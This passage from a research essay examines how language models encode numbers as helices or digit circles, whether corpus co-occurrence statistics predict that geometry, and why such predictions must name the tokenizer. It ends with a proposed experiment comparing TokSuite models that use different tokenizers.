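If the loss mainly supplies place value, other shapes that separate the digits should also work. For sums with numbers up to 999, Hong and colleagues compared the helix with a target that has one circle for each digit. Accuracy averaged over training was 88.2 percent with the helix, 84.9 percent with the digit circles and 38.2 percent without either loss, so the digit circles provided about 93 percent of the helix's gain. For two-digit numbers, a one-hot code for each digit, which contains no circles, provided 75 to 85 percent of the helix's gain.

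Learning speed is a poor way to tell whether a model uses separate digit circles or a helix, because models with either shape would learn to add at nearly the same rate. Both shapes also contain the last digit's circle.

The benefit also depends on the task. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, one shared helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points at the earlier checkpoints but lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12 points. Numbers represented on circles can be added by adding their angles, but Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplying them requires recovering their digits first. Ordinary text uses numbers for dates, prices and labels as well as sums, so a model trained on it may not learn the shape that best suits addition.

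### The geometry of digit-token models

Hong and colleagues report how quickly the digit-token models learned, but not how those models arranged the numbers. The models may have learned a helix at the last digit, separate digit circles, or something without circles. We can't tell which from their equal learning speed, because all three kinds of target helped the whole-number models.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a transformer trained from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers with digit tokens. After training, the embeddings of the ten digits lay in order of value on a circle when projected onto the directions in which they varied most, with the space token near the centre. Training on arithmetic with digit tokens can therefore produce a circle without ordinary text. But like the pentagonal prism in the other multiplication model, this circle covers only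 single digits.

Hong and colleagues train mostly on web text and change only the number tokens, so their design is closer to ordinary training than training on addition alone. For a whole-number model, they report a CKA with the helix of 0.62 without the extra loss and 0.94 with it. Their design could answer the question about geometry if they made the same calculation at the last digit of the digit-token models, which would show how close those models come to a helix. The models would also need to be compared with separate digit circles, because even the plain code for tens and units has a CKA of about 0.62 with the two-digit helix.

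## Whether a prediction from corpus counts must name the tokenizer

Text statistics exist before anyone chooses a tokenizer, so they might be enough to predict number geometry. The most developed theory of this kind is in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, by Karkada and colleagues, which derives the arrangement of a family of words from how often those words occur near each other. The theory has no term for the tokenizer, but it requires a list of items to count, and for numbers that list depends on how one splits the text.

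### Why counts can produce waves

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word in a vocabulary. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ fall within the same window of text, the entry for the pair is

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

This is 0 when two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 when they occur together three times that often, and −2 when they never do. The entry compares each pair's frequency with the frequencies of its two words, so a word doesn't get high entries just by being common.

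In earlier work, Karkada and other co-authors showed that word2vec approximately learns the strongest eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word. Multiplying it by the table only scales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's size, supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues contribute most to the shape the word vectors form.

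Now suppose that $N$ words lie in a cycle and that the entry for two of them depends only on the distance between them. It then equals $C(m-n)$ for the words at positions $m$ and $n$. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. For the months, it means that January and March have the same entry as November and January. Multiplying the table by a wave that makes $k$ turns around the cycle gives

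$$\sum_{n} C(m-n)\, e^{2\pi i k n/N} = \lambda_k\, e^{2\pi i k m/N}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{N}.$$

Multiplying by the table only scales the wave by $\lambda_k$, whatever the function $C$ is. Every table with this symmetry therefore has waves as its eigenvectors, and $C$ only determines how strong each wave is. The sine and cosine with the same number of turns have the same eigenvalue, so together they place the words on a circle.

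### A closed circle for months, an open curve for years

In the matrix built from Wikipedia counts, the entry for a pair of months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. The strongest wave then makes one turn per year, which puts the months on a closed circle. The next wave makes two turns per year and bends the circle into a saddle.

Years and number lines have ends, so their predicted coordinates are still sines and cosines but no longer make a whole number of turns. For example, if the entries fall by a factor of $e$ over half the range, the two strongest waves make about 0.65 and 1.05 turns. The first rises over most of the range, while the second rises and falls once. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. Faster, weaker waves add ripples in further dimensions.

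This open curve is neither a helix nor a set of digit circles. If $C$ falls exponentially with distance, the waves get steadily weaker as their period gets shorter, with no spike at period 10. Such a spike requires bumps in $C$ at distances of 10, 20, 30 and so on.

However, the bumps can be very small. For 1,000 numbers in a cycle with $C(d) = e^{-|d|/50}$, the eigenvalue is about 9.2 at period 100 and only 0.1 at period 10. Adding $0.01\cos(2\pi d/10)$ to $C$ makes numbers a multiple of ten apart occur together about 1 percent more often, and it raises the eigenvalue at period 10 to about 5.1, more than half the value at period 100. Whether counts predict digit periods can therefore depend on regularities so slight that fitting an exponential would hide them.

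### Years that the language model splits

Karkada and colleagues counted words in a November 2023 copy of the English Wikipedia. They removed every numeral that contained a comma or a decimal point, split the text at spaces and kept the 25,000 most frequent words. In these counts, 1987 is one word with its own row.

Their language model was Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into one token per digit. They gave it prompts such as "In the year 1987" and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They therefore compared a prediction from counts of whole years with a hidden state that the model had computed from four single-digit tokens.

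The hidden states formed an open curve like the predicted one. But years with the same last one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also had similar hidden states, which shows up as bright stripes in the table of similarities between years. Karkada and colleagues attribute the stripes to the digit tokens.

The stripes don't break the translation symmetry, because 1735 and 1835 are as far apart as 1835 and 1935. They are bumps at particular distances, which a pattern that repeats with the digits would produce and the fitted exponential lacks. Counts of whole years thus predicted the slowly varying part of the geometry but missed a faster-varying part. The tokenizer is a plausible cause, but the study didn't include a comparison with a model that has whole-year tokens. Llama 3's embeddings also group numbers by their last digit, although its tokenizer never separates the digits of a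 number below 1,000, so some of the similarity in Gemma could come from the text.

Tokenization also affected the geometry of US states. The strongest pattern in Gemma's hidden states for their names mainly distinguished two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the others, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their comparison. For calendar dates, they counted phrases such as "January 1" as single words, and the 365 dates then followed the predicted curves.

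### One short text, three sets of counts

A toy corpus shows how much the unit matters. Suppose that a text contains only the numbers 1987, 1990, 2000, 15 and 150.

| Unit | Items | Total | Count of 7 | Count of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 1987, 1990, 2000, 15, 150 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 1987, 1990, 2000, 15, 150 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 tokens | 198, 7, 199, 0, 200, 0, 15, 150 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
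| Single digits | 1, 9, 8, 7, 1, 9, 9, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 1, 5, 0 | 17 | 1 | 5 |

The numbers 7 and 0 never occur in this text, but Llama 3's tokenizer produces both as tokens because it splits the last digit off every four-digit year. In real text, the counts for the token 7 therefore combine uses of the number seven with the endings of years such as 1987 and 2007.

GPT-2's counts match the whole-number counts here because all five numbers have their own token. *Integer tokenization is insane* reports that this is true of every year from 1930 to 2020. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports single tokens for twentieth-century years and multiples of 100, and two tokens for rarer years. The counts would not match for all the years from 1700 to 2020, the range that Karkada and colleagues plotted. GPT-2 splits most of the 230 years before 1930, so their endings would again count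 as separate tokens.

The unit also changes which items count as neighbours. Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart, with a weight that falls from 16 for adjacent words to 1 for words 16 apart. In the toy corpus, 1987 and 150 are four words apart, so their weight is 13. With single-digit tokens, the 1 of 1987 and the final 0 of 150 are 16 tokens apart, so their weight is 1. If the commas and spaces between them were also counted as tokens, the two digits would be too far apart to count as a pair.

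Splitting years can also disturb the symmetry. Llama 3 splits 1987 into 198 and 7, so the token 198 starts every year in the 1980s and should often occur near 199 and near words about that decade. The token 298 has no such role. If the entries depended only on distance, the entry for 198 and 199 would equal the entry for 298 and 299, which seems unlikely. Counts of whole strings would keep the number 198 separate from the year 1987.

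### Shifts in value and shifts in digits

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other kinds of symmetry. They describe a symmetry by a group, a set of moves that one can combine and undo. They assume that applying the same move to two words leaves their entry in the table unchanged. In the simplest case, they also assume that exactly one move takes any given word to any other. The group then determines the form of the eigenvectors. If the order of the moves doesn't matter, as with shifts, the eigenvectors are waves.

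One test of the extension used the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, where the moves are transposition and inversion. The theory predicts that major and minor chords form two interleaved circles, ordered by the circle of fifths, and the counts produced almost exactly that arrangement.

The derivation below applies Storan and colleagues' theorem to the written numbers from 0 to 999, for two possible groups. They don't apply it to written numbers themselves.

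In one group, a move adds the same amount to every number, and 999 wraps around to 0. These are the integers modulo 1,000. The waves are

$$e^{2\pi i k n/1000}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 999,$$

and wave $k$ has a period of $1000/k$. Periods 100, 10, 5 and 2 correspond to $k = 10$, 100, 200 and 500. Symmetry under shifts in value therefore allows all four circles of the helix, but it doesn't favour them over periods such as 7.04 ($k = 142$). It also doesn't produce the helix's line, because a line can't wrap around.

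In the other group, a move shifts each digit separately, without carrying. Raising the tens digit of 397 by one gives 307. If $h$, $t$ and $u$ are the hundreds, tens and units digits, the waves are

$$e^{2\pi i (ah + bt + cu)/10}, \qquad a, b, c = 0, 1, \dots, 9.$$

When $b = 1$ and $a = c = 0$, the wave gives the circle for the tens digit. The circles for the other two digits have $a = 1$ or $c = 1$, with the other two values equal to zero. When more than one of the three values is nonzero, the wave mixes digits, so independent shifts allow other waves besides the digit circles. The digit circles appear alone only if the entry for two numbers is a sum of three parts, one for each digit.

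To form a circle, nearby digits must also occur together more often than distant ones. If co-occurrence depended only on whether two tens digits were the same, the waves with $b = 1, 2, \dots, 9$ would all be equally strong. The ten digit values would then be equally far apart and form no circle, as in the digit code with a single 1 per group.

Only ten of the 1,000 waves belong to both groups, and they are the ones that depend on the last digit alone. A units-digit circle is therefore compatible with either symmetry. Telling the symmetries apart requires comparing pairs of numbers in the counts.

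| Pair | Difference in value | Shift in hundreds, tens and units |
|---|---|---|
| 344 and 345 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 349 and 350 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 344 and 355 | 11 | 0, 1, 1 |

If the counts are symmetric under shifts in value, the entry for the pair 349 and 350 must equal the entry for 344 and 345. If they are symmetric under shifts in digits, it must equal the entry for 344 and 355.

### Do real counts have either symmetry?

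Neither study measured this for the numbers from 0 to 999, but Storan and colleagues describe a way to do it. They replace each entry in the table with the average of the entries that would be equal under the symmetry, and measure how much of the variation in the original table these averages explain. They then shuffle the words' labels to see how much the averages would explain by chance.

The averages explained 87 percent of the variation for the months in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. They explained 82 percent for the chords, and none of 2,000 shuffles came close. Approximate symmetry can therefore still give good predictions.

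The same method would allow a fair comparison between the two number symmetries, one under shifts in value and the other under shifts in digits. A table for 1,000 numbers has about 500,000 distinct entries. The first symmetry reduces them to 501 averages and the second to 504, so neither hypothesis is much more flexible than the other.

Both symmetries probably fail for some numbers. Shifts in value make 999 and 0 neighbours, which they are not in ordinary use. Shifts in digits turn 347 into 047, but people write 47, and models represent two-digit numbers differently from three-digit ones. Both symmetries also require 100 and 200 to have the same entry as 137 and 237, but people may use round numbers together, as in "100 or 200 people". The table corrects for how common 100 and 200 are, but not for this tendency to appear together.

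Even the years, which fit the theory well, depart from it at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the curve there, which appear because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years.

The kind of text also matters. Storan and colleagues looked for the positions of stars and constellations in word counts. They found them in four observing guides totaling 131,000 words, but not in the Wikipedia sample, which is 130 times as long and mostly uses the same names in other senses. Numbers also have several uses, such as prices, dates, page numbers and arithmetic. Each use could have a different symmetry, and a web corpus mixes them all.

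If the entries were a sum of separate parts for each digit, the predicted vectors would store the digits separately. The kappa of Llama-3-8B's embeddings at period 3 is too high for vectors that only store digits separately, so either the counts relate digits to each other or the model learns more than these counts contain.

### Why the tokenizer should be named

A model learns embeddings for tokens, so the tokenizer determines which vectors a prediction about embeddings can describe. The symmetry theorem, for example, needs exactly one word for each move in the group. A tokenizer with a token for every integer from 0 to 999 provides one for each of the 1,000 shifts, but GPT-2 lacks 181 of those tokens. Mistral 7B's tokenizer has only ten number tokens, one for each digit, so the prediction that number embeddings have a circle of period 100 is neither true nor false of that model.

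A prediction from corpus counts must also name the tokenizer because the tokenizer determines how often each token occurs. Llama 3 and Mistral both have an embedding for the token 7, but Mistral also uses that token for the 7 in 70 and 175. A single count of "7" in the text therefore can't be the right input for predictions about both models.

Experiments on addition also support this view, since changing the tokens changed the embeddings that models learned from the same kind of problem. But a model trained only on sums has no other words to learn about numbers from, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary text.

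### Why it might be left out

One could count whole number strings, however the tokenizer splits them, and predict the hidden state at a number's last token rather than the embeddings. Karkada and colleagues did this with years in Gemma 2 and predicted the overall curve correctly, even though the model never received a year as one token. Digit probes are similarly accurate on Llama 3 and Mistral, which also suggests that hidden states can be more alike than embeddings.

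Some independent evidence suggests that models treat split strings as units. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) searches for multi-token strings that a model handles like single vocabulary items. Its highest-scoring examples include "1992 births" and "19th-century", each seven tokens long. If a model builds such units, counting them makes more sense than counting their tokens. But these examples are phrases, so they don't show whether "1992" is a unit by itself, and each occurred only two or three times in the text searched.

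The geometry may not depend much on the counts for the numbers themselves. Karkada and colleagues zeroed every entry recording which months occur together, and word vectors with 1,000 coordinates still placed the months in the right order on a circle.

They explain this with a latent variable, in this case the time of year. "Ski" occurs more in winter and "beach" more in summer, so how often each month appears with such words indicates its place in the year. The season affects so many words that the eigenvalues associated with it are large, and changing a few entries in the matrix hardly changes the eigenvectors. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the words from "one" to "seventeen" were no help.

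Numbers might have a similar protection. Historical time affects many words, from "telegraph" to "website", and could keep the years in order even if a tokenizer changed some of their counts. However, changing the tokenizer is a much larger intervention than removing the month pairs. A word's coordinate on a given wave depends on its whole row in the table:

$$\phi_k(i) = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\sum_j M^{\star}_{ij}\,\phi_k(j).$$

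For each month, the experiment changed only 12 of the 25,000 entries in this sum. A tokenizer that adds year endings to the counts for 7 can change every entry in the row for 7, and a single-digit tokenizer removes the row for 347.

The protection should also be weaker for digit periods than for slow patterns, because it depends on many words varying with the latent variable. Plenty of words vary with the century, but most words that appear with 347 are equally likely to appear with 348.

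A prediction about embeddings must therefore name the tokenizer, but one about hidden states at the last token could in principle use counts of whole strings without naming it. This is most plausible for a slow pattern, such as the order of the years. Existing studies don't show whether it works for digit periods.

### A test with one corpus and two tokenizers

A decisive test would be to train the same model on the same text with two different tokenizers, then check whether counts of whole numbers predict the geometry of number representations equally well in both. The fourteen models in *TokSuite* closely approximate this setup. The best pair to compare is probably the models that use Llama 3.2's tokenizer and Mistral's Tekken tokenizer.

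| | Llama 3.2 tokenizer | Tekken |
|---|---|---|
| Digits per number token | up to three | one |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 | about 130,000 |
| Text seen in training | 452 GB | 437 GB |

The two vocabularies are almost the same size, and the two models were trained on nearly the same amount of text. A pair that included GPT-2's tokenizer would be much less evenly matched, because the model with that tokenizer was trained on only 264 GB. *TokSuite* also reconstructs and releases the text each model was trained on, so a researcher can take the counts from exactly that text.

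Any token in both models' vocabularies, such as the digit 7, started training with the same embedding in each model, so starting values can't explain a difference between its final embeddings. Each model also has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, and both are worth examining because token frequencies affect them differently.

The two tokenizers still differ in many words unrelated to numbers. A stricter comparison would train new models with a shared vocabulary and change only the number tokens, as Hong and colleagues did for addition, and would use several random seeds for each tokenizer.

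The test itself could proceed as follows:

1. **Count in several units.** Build the table $M^{\star}$ from whole number strings, from Llama 3.2 tokens and from single digits. Measure the window in characters, so that it covers the same stretch of text each time.
2. **Make the predictions before examining the models.** The table for whole strings predicts how similar any two numbers from 100 to 999 should be. The table for single digits covers only ten items, so its prediction for 347 has to be a sum of vectors for 3, 4 and 7, with a different weight for each position.
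3. **Read the hidden states in two places.** Put the numbers from 100 to 999 in the same sentences for both models. Record the hidden state at each number's last token and at the word that follows.
4. **Compare the similarities.** Check how well each prediction matches the measured similarities between numbers, layer by layer.
5. **Test separability and shape.** Measure kappa at period 3, and check whether the numbers within a decade spread out along the period-100 circle or cluster at one point.

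The word after the number matters because the number's last token gives the single-digit model the last digit before any computation. If the next word is "people" in both cases, its embedding contains no digit, so any information about the number at that position must have come through attention. A negative result there would be hard to interpret, because a model might not move information about the number to that position.

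Fourier spikes would be the wrong measure because they could appear under both tokenizers without supporting the theory. Models still developed them when Fu and colleagues redrew every number token in the training text at random. In that text, all number tokens have the same expected relation to the surrounding words, so their rows in $M^{\star}$ should be identical apart from sampling noise, and the theory predicts no geometry.

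The same alteration would be a good control for the new test. On text with redrawn numbers, both the predicted and the measured similarities should lose their order. Redrawing whole numbers rather than tokens would give both models the same altered text. Shuffling the labels of the numbers would be another control, showing how good a match can arise by chance. The months can serve as a positive control if both tokenizers keep the same month names whole. Both models should then arrange those names in a similar circle, and if they don't, something other than the number tokens has changed the geometry.

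Training a word2vec model on the same text would help to interpret a failed prediction. The theory describes vectors of this kind, and in Fu and colleagues' experiments, last digits were much less separable in them than in a transformer's embeddings. If the counts predict the word2vec vectors but not the hidden states of either language model, the prediction fails because language models learn more than pair counts, not because the theory leaves out the tokenizer.

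| Result for counts of whole numbers | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| They predict both models about equally well | Predictions about hidden states can leave the tokenizer out |
| They predict both models' slow patterns, but digit periods in only one | Predictions about digit periods have to name the tokenizer |
| They predict only the model with whole-number tokens | The theory works where the counted unit is a token |
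| They predict neither model | Pair counts are not enough with either tokenizer |

The stripes in Gemma 2 make the second result the most likely, but a simpler experiment could first establish whether digit tokens cause them. It would compare how three of the *TokSuite* models represent the years from 1930 to 2020. The years 1977 and 1987 both end in the token 7 with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and with Tekken, while GPT-2's tokenizer keeps each year whole. If shared tokens cause the stripes, years ten apart should be unusually similar with the first two tokenizers but not with GPT-2's. If the stripes are just as bright with GPT-2's tokenizer, they come from the text, and counts of whole years should also contain them.
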